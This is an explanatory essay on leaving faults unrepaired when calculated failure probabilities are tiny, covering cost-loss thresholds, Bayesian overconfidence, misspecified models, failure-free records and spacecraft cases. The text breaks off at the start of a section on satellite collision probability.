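# Irreversible decisions made on near-zero failure probabilities

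## The decision to leave a fault unrepaired

Engineers often leave a possible fault in a machine unrepaired. Repair takes money, time or spare parts, and a calculation may show that the fault will almost certainly do no harm. On the ground, engineers can usually reverse this decision, because a technician can go back to the part when a new symptom appears. The operators of a distant spacecraft may be unable to do so. The decision is hard when the calculated probability of failure is close to zero, a failure would do great damage, and nobody can reverse the choice afterwards.

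The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. A space probe is decades from its destination. Its operators suspect faults in three parts (a coolant valve, the drive that points the antenna, and one scientific instrument), but the probe has the resources for only two repairs. After the next manoeuvre, the parts can never be repaired. Each repair counts as a loss of 1 unit, on the same scale as the other losses, and a repaired part never fails.

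| Part | Probability of failure | Loss if it fails | Expected loss if left alone | Gain from repair, less its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant valve | about 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | −0.999 |
| Antenna drive | 0.04 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Instrument | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause, which gives the average loss over many imagined repetitions. If a million identical probes flew on with the valve unrepaired, about one would fail and lose 1,000 units, an average of 0.001 units per probe. Repairing every valve would cost a million units and prevent a loss of about 1,000 units.

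The operators therefore repair the antenna drive and the instrument. Their total expected cost is 2.001 units, which is 2 for the repairs and 0.001 for the unrepaired valve. The total would be 5 if they repaired the valve and the antenna drive, and 6 if they repaired the valve and the instrument. They would leave the valve alone even with resources for a third repair, since fixing all three parts costs 3 units.

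### The repair threshold

If p is the probability of failure, L the loss and C the cost of repair, then leaving the part alone costs pL on average and repairing it costs C. Repair is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L, the repair threshold. This threshold is 0.1 for the instrument, 0.01 for the antenna drive and 0.001 for the valve, so the operators should repair the valve at a much lower probability of failure than the other parts. The calculated probability is about a thousand times lower than the valve's threshold.

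If the two repairs compete for the same resources, repairing the valve would take priority over repairing the instrument only if the valve's expected loss were above 3, which means a failure probability above 0.003. Between 0.001 and 0.003, the valve repair would still be worthwhile, but the instrument repair would be a better use of the resources.

The same rule appears in many fields. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, call it the standard cost-loss model and apply it to a system that must send an answer to a human reviewer or release it unchecked. If the probability of a fault is 0.30, review is worthwhile when it costs 0.20 of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 0.40. They also compare each kind of mistake with perfect foresight. An unnecessary review wastes C, and a missed fault costs L − C more than reviewing the answer would have.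 For the valve, these figures are 1 and 999.

Repairs do not always work, so the rule needs a small change. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, study non-destructive evaluation (NDE), meaning inspection methods that leave the part intact. In their version of the rule, repair is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the repair cost, which means it must reduce the probability of failure by more than C/L. In their hypothetical example, repairing a structure costs 1 and failure costs 800. The probability of failure is about 0.0012 without repair and 0.0001 with it. The expected cost is 0.94 for doing nothing and 1.08 for repair, so doing nothing is the better choice before any inspection.

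That decision is close, since a failure probability about 15 per cent higher would reverse it. An engineer who knows how rough such estimates are would hesitate. The probe's operators seem to have far less reason to hesitate, because their estimate would have to be off by a factor of a thousand to change their decision. Their confidence depends entirely on the size of that estimate, so it matters how they arrived at it.

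### Where the one in a million comes from

The operators start with no idea whether the valve is sound or defective, so they set the odds at 1 to 1. This is their prior, the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing the evidence.

The operators then run twenty checks, and the valve passes all of them. To learn from a pass, they need to know its likelihood, which is the probability of that result if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose a sound valve passes a check 80 per cent of the time and a defective one 40 per cent of the time. A pass is then twice as likely if the valve is sound. Engineers can estimate these figures by trying the inspection method on specimens whose condition they already know.

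Bayes' rule combines the two. The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence, its posterior, is proportional to its prior multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence. With only two hypotheses it is easiest to work in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

One pass turns odds of 1 to 1 into 2 to 1 in favour of a sound valve, and the probability of a defect falls from one half to one third. This is weak evidence. But each further pass doubles the odds again, and after twenty passes they stand at 2²⁰ to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1. The probability of a defect is then 0.00000095, which the table rounds to one in a million. (The example treats a defective valve as certain to fail and a sound one as certain to last. Otherwise the operators would have to multiply by the chance that each kind of valve fails, and add the results.)

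After eight passes, the probability of a defect is 1 in 257, or about 0.004, and the valve would still displace the instrument on the repair list. After nine, it is 1 in 513, and the instrument stays on the list. After ten, it is 1 in 1,025, just under the repair threshold. The other ten checks make the decision look 1,024 times safer without changing what the operators do.

A posterior is concentrated when it puts nearly all its weight on one hypothesis or a narrow range of values. A tail outcome is a possible outcome that receives very little weight, such as the failure of this valve. Multiplying likelihood ratios produces concentrated posteriors quickly, but it is legitimate only under certain conditions. Tammet and colleagues state that the main condition is that the pieces of evidence must be independent of each other given the true answer. Twenty checks through the same sensor could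 easily fail this condition.

### Decision-theoretic troubleshooting

The standard formulation of repair problems under uncertainty is decision-theoretic troubleshooting. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, begin with a device that does not work and look for a cheap sequence of tests and repairs that will make it work. The quantity to minimise is the expected cost of repair. Suppose that nobody can inspect the components directly, so that the only way to rule one out is to replace it. If component i is the culprit with probability pᵢ and costs Cᵢ to replace, the expected cost is

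C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)C₃ + …

The technician always pays for the first replacement, but pays for each later one only if the earlier ones did not fix the fault. Swapping two neighbouring components in the sequence and comparing the average costs shows that the one with the higher ratio of probability to cost should come first. For example, the fault might lie in component A, with probability 0.6 and a cost of 3, or in component B, with probability 0.4 and a cost of 1. Their ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, so B should be replaced first. That order costs 2.8 on average, against 3.4 for starting with A.

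Breese and Heckerman applied this ordering to printers, cars, copiers and gas turbines, and Microsoft shipped a troubleshooter for printing problems with its Windows 95 support kit. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the same ordering for customer-support agents built on language models, which ask first about the fault with the highest probability per turn of conversation. The rule is exact when there is one fault.

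The troubleshooting rule's conditions fit the probe poorly, though. In the basic version, the device has already failed, exactly one component is responsible, and the technician tests the device after each repair and stops when it works. The probe is still working, any number of its three suspect parts may be defective, from none to all, and no test after a repair will confirm that the operators chose the right part. The rule also leaves out the size of the loss, because the technician carries on until the device is repaired, whatever the order. Ranking the probe's parts by probability divided by cost puts the instrument first and the antenna drive second, while ranking them by expected loss reverses these two. The valve comes last in both rankings, so the operators never reach it, whereas a printer technician who underrates a component reaches it only a few minutes late.

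A more general formulation includes the losses again. For each action, the decision-maker multiplies the utility (the value of the outcome) under each hypothesis about the state of the system by the probability of that hypothesis, then adds the results to get the action's expected utility. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, describe Vista, a system built on this principle for NASA's Mission Control in Houston. Vista helped flight engineers interpret data from the Space Shuttle's engines, and its second version went into service in 1993. When the probability of an anomaly passed a small threshold, Vista displayed possible faults in order of likelihood and possible actions in order of expected utility.

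The two lists may differ, since a likely fault may be harmless and an unlikely one fatal. During an engine burn, the engineers might have to choose between continuing, which could destroy the orbiter, and stopping too early, which could force it to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry also included sensor failures in the model, so a strange reading could count as evidence of a faulty sensor as well as of a faulty engine.

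### Why distant missions face the choice

Physical constraints limit repairs on a spacecraft far from Earth. *The Threat of Uncertainty*, by Stromgren, Goodliff and colleagues, examines crewed missions to Mars that would last 1,000 to 1,200 days. The International Space Station keeps many spare parts on board, can receive more from Earth, and is close enough for its crew to return quickly. A Mars crew could not be resupplied after departure or get home quickly. All the critical spares would have to travel with the crew or be sent ahead, and every kilogram of them would compete with propellant.

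Planners must then use estimated failure rates to choose which failures to carry spares for. Stromgren and colleagues calculate that 5,984 kilograms of spares would give the habitat a reliability of 0.99 if those rates were known exactly. Once they allow for uncertainty in the rates, the reliability they can expect with 95 per cent confidence drops to 0.92 under favourable assumptions and 0.63 under unfavourable ones. The errors do not cancel out, because a part that fails less often than expected adds little reliability when spares already cover it, while a few parts that fail much more often can cause the system to fail.

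Distance also slows diagnosis. A signal to Mars can take up to 22 minutes each way, and a single exchange with Voyager 1, now a light-day from Earth, takes two days (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). The first alarm may not show what is wrong. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes an alarm on the International Space Station on January 14, 2015 that indicated a leak of toxic ammonia. Software shut off the ventilation and the crew withdrew to the Russian segment. But the other expected signs of a leak were missing, and ground controllers traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. Air measurements found no ammonia.

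Lopez-Francos and colleagues imagine the same alarm on the way to Mars, with no ground team available in real time. In their scenario, the crew notices no irritation or haze, which makes a leak less probable, but the module stays isolated because a real leak would be so serious. In terms of expected loss, a less likely hypothesis still determines the action when its consequences are bad enough. Isolation also gives a robot time to inspect the module. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), however, inspecting first has value only when the decision-maker's beliefs assign some probability to each side of the threshold for acting.

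Actual missions have left faults in place. One of the two solar arrays on Lucy, a NASA spacecraft bound for the Trojan asteroids, failed to open fully and latch after its launch in October 2021. NASA was concerned that firing the main engine might damage the unlatched array. The team could run the primary and backup motors together to pull harder on a snarled lanyard, or it could leave the array as it was, producing more than 90 per cent of its expected power. According to NASA, each option carried some risk. The team ran both motors seven times in May and June 2022, and the array opened further but did not latch. Another attempt in December barely moved it.

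In January 2023 NASA suspended the effort. The team used engineering models calibrated with spacecraft data to estimate that the array was over 98 per cent deployed and strong enough for the 12-year mission, and judged the risk acceptable. The announcement contains no failure probability to compare with a threshold. The decision was also less final than the probe's, since the team planned to watch the array during the first main engine burn in February 2024 and to reconsider when the spacecraft returned towards Earth that autumn.

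Juno's operators left two faulty valves unrepaired and stopped depending on them, an option missing from the probe example. The helium valves, part of the main engine's plumbing, took several minutes to open instead of a few seconds. The team gave up a planned burn that would have shortened the spacecraft's orbit around Jupiter from 53 days to 14, and kept the longer orbit (JPL, *NASA's Juno to Remain in Current Orbit at Jupiter*, 2017).

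The nearest parallel to the probe is Europa Clipper, which is travelling to Jupiter to study one of its moons. In May 2024, a few months before launch, the team learned that transistors similar to those on board were failing at lower radiation doses than expected, and NASA said that some were likely to fail near Jupiter. *NASA's $5 billion Europa Clipper mission may not be able to handle Jupiter's radiation* reported that replacing them was not simple. After four months of tests, the project concluded that the transistors would degrade during the worst exposures of the 49 flybys and recover in the three weeks between flybys. In ABC News' *NASA spacecraft to study Jupiter moon's underground ocean cleared for October launch*, the project manager expressed "high confidence" in completing the mission. NASA (2026) reports that the spacecraft flew past Earth on December 3, 2026. It has not yet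 reached Jupiter, where the prediction will be tested.

### Where the decision can go wrong

If the probe's operators leave the valve alone and it fails, that does not prove they made a mistake, because one such valve in a million would fail even if their probability estimate were exact. Any mistake would be in the probability, the estimate of the loss, or the rule they used to decide based on the two, and each would need a different remedy.

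The probability has to be wrong by a factor of about a thousand to change the decision here. Only ten of the twenty checks account for that factor, so if those ten contributed nothing new, the valve's risk would be almost exactly at the threshold. Ordinary tests of accuracy can also miss such errors. Tammet and colleagues show that methods of combining evidence can assign substantially different probabilities and still agree on every decision that depends on whether the probability is above or below one half. Scoring the operators on how often they correctly called a valve "sound" or "defective" would therefore not distinguish a stated risk of one in a million from one of one in a hundred, even though, with a threshold of 0.001, they would leave the valve alone in the first case and repair it in the second.

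The loss estimate could also be wrong. At a failure probability of one in a million, the loss would have to be about a million units, instead of 1,000, to justify the repair. Errors in the probability and the loss multiply, so a probability that is too low by a factor of 100 and a loss that is too low by a factor of 10 are enough to bring the valve to break-even. Losses are also hard to put on one scale. For Vista, Horvitz and Barry had to weigh how much of its target velocity the Shuttle would reach against the chance of damaging an engine. Adding the losses, as in the probe example, would be wrong if a coolant failure ended the mission and made the other two repairs worthless.

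Finally, the rule itself is open to dispute, even though both numbers may be right. Minimising expected loss means treating a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 units as equal to the certain loss of a thousandth of a unit. This is easy to defend for someone who makes the same decision many times, but less obviously right for a single probe. A rule based only on the worst possible outcome would have the operators repair the valve, however small its probability of failure. Some industries have long done without the calculation. Bismut and Straub describe inspection standards, in nuclear power for instance, under which engineers repair every defect they detect, because unnecessary repairs seem negligible compared with the safety of the plant. But that policy requires enough repairs for every defect, and the probe's operators can make only two repairs for three suspect parts.

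Each kind of evidence about these errors has limits. Mathematical results can show how a method produces probabilities that are too low, and what each decision rule would choose in a given case, but not how often engineers meet such cases. Records that compare predicted failure rates with actual failures give a better idea of that frequency, although directly checking a claim of one in a million would take millions of trials. Reports on individual missions record what the operators knew and chose, but investigators look hardest at the missions that went wrong. In experiments with people and with automated planners, researchers can repeat the same choice many times and vary one condition at a time, but the losses are usually imaginary.

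## How a calculated failure probability falls too low

The operators can apply Bayes' rule without any arithmetic mistake and still get a failure probability that is far too low, by enough to reverse their decision about the valve. They may have counted the same evidence several times, used a model that leaves out the valve's actual condition, relied on too short a record, or simplified the calculation so that a computer could finish it.

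### Evidence counted more than once

Each of the twenty checks doubled the odds only because the operators treated the checks as independent. Suppose that all twenty used the same sensor and together give only as much information as five independent checks. The odds that the valve is sound are then 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, and the probability of a defect is 1/33, or about 0.03. The expected loss from leaving the valve alone rises from 0.001 units to about 30, which puts the valve at the top of the repair list. Repairing the valve and the antenna drive would give an expected loss of 5 units, compared with about 32 for the original plan.

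A small correlation between readings can remove most of the information they would provide if they were independent. If every pair of n readings has the same correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent readings. At a correlation of 0.16, twenty readings are equivalent to about five independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about six. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide to the effect on a likelihood ratio.

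A sensor that sticks is a more extreme case. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse tests that a rare hidden fault can make useless. Their method carries over to the valve. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sensor is stuck and reports a pass whatever the valve's condition. With a working sensor, a sound valve passes all twenty checks with probability 0.8²⁰, about 0.0115, and a defective one with probability 0.4²⁰, about 1 in 91 million. With a stuck sensor, both always pass. The odds in favour of a sound valve are therefore

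(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0115) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00000001) ≈ 2.1

and the probability of a defect is about 0.32. The first six passes reduce it to about 0.05, but after that every further pass raises it. Even a sound valve should fail one check in five, so a long unbroken run is evidence of a stuck sensor, and a stuck sensor reveals nothing about the valve. A 1 in 87,000 chance of a stuck sensor is enough to bring the valve up to its repair threshold.

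Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. In their example, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent. But 1 line-up in 100 is so badly run that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect, whether or not they are guilty. If the suspect was initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict.

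Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so k rounds reduce the chance of error to 4⁻ᵏ or less. After 64 rounds it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, a common security target. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number, and they put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. Extra rounds don't reduce that chance, so the real probability of accepting a non-prime is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated one. Error-correcting memory removes most of the gap.

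Engineers often multiply the failure probabilities of a main system and its backup to get the probability that both fail, but the result is too low if the two tend to fail together. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses programs that separate teams write for the same task, in the hope that their faults will differ. Experiments found that this improves reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, because the teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each program fails independently a tenth of the time, both fail on 1 input in 10,000.

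### A model that leaves out the truth

The operators' model assumes the valve is either sound or defective, but a real valve might be neither. A statistical model is misspecified when its assumptions exclude the process that produces the data. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly in practice.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to the posterior in this situation. As data accumulate, and under certain conditions, the posterior ends up entirely within a particular set of the model's hypotheses. As *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains, these are the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If g(x) is the actual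 probability of a result x and f(x) is the probability under a hypothesis, the relative entropy is

D(g‖f) = Σ g(x) log [g(x)/f(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual probabilities and a hypothesis is zero if the hypothesis gives every result its actual probability, and positive otherwise. If one hypothesis has a smaller divergence than all the others, the posterior concentrates on it, even if that hypothesis is wrong.

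The reason is that small differences add up. After n independent observations, the logarithm of the posterior odds of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 is approximately

log (prior odds) + n × [D(g‖f₂) − D(g‖f₁)]

If hypothesis 1 is even slightly closer to the truth, the bracket is positive and the odds in its favour grow without limit as n increases. Its distance from the truth, D(g‖f₁), does not depend on n, so more data make the operators more confident in hypothesis 1 without making it more accurate. Jewson contrasts this with a poorly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

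Suppose the valve is worn. It passes 65 per cent of its checks and will certainly fail during the mission. Each pass still counts 2 to 1 in favour of a sound valve, and each failed check counts 3 to 1 against, because a defective valve fails checks three times as often as a sound one. Both descriptions are wrong, but "sound" is closer, with a relative entropy of 0.061 compared with 0.127 for "defective". After 100 independent checks with 65 passes, the odds are 2⁶⁵/3³⁵, or about 740 to 1, in favour of a sound valve. The calculated probability of a defect is then 0.0014, which is still above the repair threshold. After 200 checks with 130 passes, it is about two in a million, which is below the threshold, so the operators do not repair a valve that is certain to fail.

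The same data contain a clear warning, because a sound valve would pass about 160 of 200 checks and 130 is more than five standard deviations below that. But Bayes' rule only compares the model's hypotheses with each other, so the operators would have to compare the results with the model's predictions separately.

When two wrong hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior can become extreme in either direction. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two hypotheses, one that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time and the other that it does so 60 per cent of the time. The tosses don't favour either hypothesis on average, yet after 1,000 tosses one of the two has a posterior above 0.99 in about 73 per cent of data sets. After a million tosses, this happens in more than 99 per cent. Yang and Zhu then change the first hypothesis to 42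 per cent, which is slightly closer to the truth. Its posterior eventually approaches 1, but after 1,000 tosses the worse hypothesis still has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of data sets.

They suggest this is a major reason why biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees so often report probabilities close to 1. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, on five species of great apes, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Other researchers have changed the model of evolution and obtained conflicting trees from the same data, each with a very high probability.

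A wrong assumption about measurement noise can have a similar effect on a single estimated quantity. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) give an example in which readings scatter more widely than the model assumes, so the posterior settles on the right average but is too narrow. If the actual scatter is three times the assumed one, a nominal 95 per cent range contains the true average only about 49 per cent of the time, however many readings there are. The effect on a tail outcome is much greater. If a danger level is five standard errors above the estimate, the calculated probability that the true average exceeds it is about 3 in 10 million. With the correct standard error, the danger level is only 1.7 standard errors away, and the probability is about 1 in 20.

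The posterior also isn't guaranteed to concentrate on the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen fitted curves to simulated data. The true curve was a flat line, with about half of the points exactly on it and the rest scattered around it. The model wrongly assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The available curves included the flat line, which had substantial prior weight, but as data accumulated the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. Their remedy is tempering, which gives the evidence less weight.

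The high confidence also depends on how large the analyst assumes the model's errors could be. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) considers priors that allow for a wrong model but treat the error as very small. If the prior instead gives some weight to larger errors, and the model does not fit the data, the posterior may no longer concentrate. In the paper's examples with heavy-tailed priors, a worse fit leads to a wider posterior, as an engineer would want.

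### A prior probability of zero

The worn valve went unnoticed because the operators' model gave valve wear a prior probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence can raise a prior of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that is not a matter of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

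A very small prior differs in practice from a prior of zero because enough evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the operators start by giving a defect a probability of one in a billion, and each failed check multiplies the odds of a defect by 3. Since 3¹⁹ is about 1.16 billion, nineteen failed checks in a row make a defect more likely than not. If the operators start from zero, the probability stays at zero however many checks fail.

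Engineers usually give a failure zero probability by leaving it out of the risk model, which adds up only the failures that somebody thought to list. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, compare this method with estimating the rate of fatal car accidents by imagining every way in which people might crash. An analyst without accident statistics, and especially one without much driving experience, would leave out a great deal. There are no such statistics for a new spacecraft, and the risk model cannot include failure modes that nobody has thought of.

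A calculated failure probability can be far too low if it omits one likely cause of failure, however precisely the other causes are estimated. Suppose the twenty checks test for leaks, but the valve also has a 1 in 500 chance of seizing in the cold, which nobody has considered. Its total failure probability is then about 0.002. Almost all of that comes from the seizure risk, which another thousand leak checks would not reduce. The expected loss is 2 units, twice the cost of the repair, although the instrument would still be the better choice for the second repair.

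The way organisations build risk models can make such omissions more likely. Youngblood and Dezfuli observe that a team that has to show a system meets a risk target tends to stop modelling once the answer looks good enough. The team may also have relied on marginal backup capabilities to reach the target. They conclude that people should be sceptical of extremely low failure probabilities and assume large uncertainty. Fixing newly discovered faults does not necessarily bring the system into line with the model, since each modification can introduce new faults. Youngblood and Dezfuli still prefer a risk model to none, partly because engineers can use it to ask which reliability claims the result depends on.

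Spreading the prior over more possibilities avoids a probability of zero, but the posterior can still be untrustworthy. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that if a quantity has one fixed true value, some false statements about it will often receive high probability, a problem known as false confidence.

### Records without failures

Engineers may have no detailed model of a part and only know that it has never failed. Suppose it has worked n times, and that each use has the same independent probability p of failure. The probability of a record without failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common upper bound on p is the value at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

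(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure probability, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After a hundred uses without a failure, the upper limit is therefore about 3 per cent.

The Bayesian calculation gives an average instead of a bound. If the engineers start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the posterior after n successes is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. This is a beta distribution, and its mean is

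∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The table applies both formulas to a valve that needs to work once more, with a loss of 1,000 units if it fails.

| Uses without failure | Upper bound, 3/n | Posterior mean, 1/(n + 2) | Expected loss at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.00033 | 0.33 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000033 | 0.00033 |

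After twenty successful checks, the operators calculated a failure probability of one in a million. They assumed that the valve had to be one of two types with known pass rates, so each pass was evidence for one type over the other. Without that assumption, twenty successful uses leave the posterior mean failure probability far above the repair threshold of 0.001, and lowering it to one in a million would take about a million successful uses.

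The calculated failure probability also depends heavily on the prior. A beta prior has two parameters, a and b, and after n successes the mean is a/(a + b + n). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. If an engineer chooses a = 0.001 and b = 1 instead, twenty successes give a mean of about 0.00005, well below the threshold. The record is the same in both cases, so the decision to leave the valve alone would result from the engineer's choice of a.

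Littlewood and Strigini apply this reasoning to software that lives depend on. One requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They ask how much testing it would take to show that a system is this reliable.

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). Starting from a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, Littlewood and Strigini find that after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is

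t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that this prior is unrealistic, since nobody is this ignorant about a carefully designed system. They instead work out what an engineer would have to believe before the test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one of their examples, the engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has an even chance of running for a million more. The engineer must already have given it a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the test added very little confidence.

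Combining several kinds of evidence can strengthen the prior belief that a system is reliable, but not enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If a company has succeeded in all n of its similar projects, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fall short. Fixing faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In test data from one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

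Some complex products have been extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from many copies in service, and a probe of a new design has no such history. They advise designing systems so that no single program has to be that reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, which never allowed engineers to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

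Bayesian methods can estimate rare events accurately when there are enough data. *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events* (Fudenberg, He and Imhof, 2017) proves that the estimate is probably close to the true probability, in relative terms, once the expected number of events (the number of trials times the true probability) exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the prior and the accuracy required, but not on how rare the event is. Earlier results required the expected number of events to grow without limit as the event became rarer. With a uniform prior, 250 expected events, or 250 million trials for a one-in-a-million failure, are enough to give at least an 80 per cent chance of an estimate within 20 per cent of the true probability.

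An engineer with no failures on record almost certainly has far too little data to estimate a near-zero failure probability. With so little data, the estimate can be too high or too low. In the counterexamples of Fudenberg and colleagues, it is more than twice the true probability because there are too few data to show how rare the event is. A short record without failures also gives a fairly high estimate under a uniform prior. The estimate becomes too low when engineers treat a lack of failures as proof of safety or use a confident prior that they cannot justify.

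### Approximations that drop a small risk

Even with the right model and good data, the exact posterior may be too complicated to compute. Analysts then replace it with a simpler distribution, often a single bell curve (a Gaussian). The simpler distribution may fit most of the posterior well but leave out the part that should determine the decision.

*Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates this with a nuclear power plant whose temperature the operator can only estimate. Shutting the plant down causes a moderate loss, while leaving it on above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior for the temperature has a large peak at safe values and a small second peak around the critical one. The operator should shut the plant down according to the exact posterior, but leaves it on when using either of two standard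 Gaussian approximations.

An invented example shows how much probability can disappear. Suppose 98 per cent of the posterior probability lies in a peak at 300 degrees and 2 per cent in a peak at 400 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the critical temperature is 380 degrees.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 380 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, two peaks | 302 | 17.2 | 0.02 |
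| Gaussian with the same mean and spread | 302 | 17.2 | 0.000003 |
| Gaussian fitted to the main peak | 300 | 10 | 0.0000000000000006 |

A Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the exact posterior puts the risk of a meltdown at about three in a million instead of 1 in 50. If a meltdown costs 1,000 units and a shutdown costs 1, using the Gaussian lowers the expected loss from leaving the plant on from about 20 units to about 0.003.

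The Gaussian on the main peak comes from variational inference, a widely used method that searches for the simple distribution q with the smallest relative entropy D(q‖p) to the exact posterior p. This measure heavily penalises q for putting weight where p has almost none, such as the gap between the two peaks. Leaving out the small peak adds only −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, because the measure does not take into account that this peak represents a meltdown.

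Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose choosing the approximation by the quality of the decisions it leads to, which they call loss calibration. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) applies this idea to another standard method, expectation propagation, and returns to the reactor example. Both standard methods led to the decision to leave the reactor on, as did an earlier loss-calibrated version of variational inference. Only the new method led to a shutdown. Its Gaussian looks like a poor fit to the posterior, but it gives enough weight to the dangerous temperatures.

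Morais and Pillow also compared the methods on simulated classification problems in which one kind of mistake was worse than the other. All the methods came close to the best possible decisions, and loss calibration made no statistically significant difference. The reactor example shows a serious failure, but it was chosen to produce that failure, so it gives little reason to expect the same in most problems.

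### How large and how often

These theorems and examples show that the errors can happen and how large they can be, but not how often engineers face the situations they assume, such as a stuck sensor or a missing hypothesis. The 14.8 per cent that Yang and Zhu report is a share of the data sets that one fair coin would produce, not the share of real analyses that go wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen write that whether their problem arises with real data needs further study. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents overconfident probabilities in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, so the problem does occur in practice, but a few cases are not enough to estimate how often.

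## Satellite collision warnings and the false confidence theorem

Satellite operators often decide against moving a satellite because the calculated probability of a collision is small. They calculate this probability when tracking data suggest that the satellite will pass close to another object, an event known as a conjunction, and they usually move the satellite only if the probability exceeds a threshold. A manoeuvre uses fuel and interrupts the mission, while a collision can destroy the satellite and scatter debris that endangers others. The choice is similar to the one in the probe example, with the manoeuvre in place of the repair.

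*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes a NASA group that ignored conjunctions with a collision probability below 1 in 10 million and treated those above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. The European Space Agency (ESA) generally uses a threshold of about 1 in 10,000 for satellites in low orbits. *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues, 2024) reports that this threshold removes about 90 per cent of the collision risk and requires one to three manoeuvres a year.

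### The collision probability

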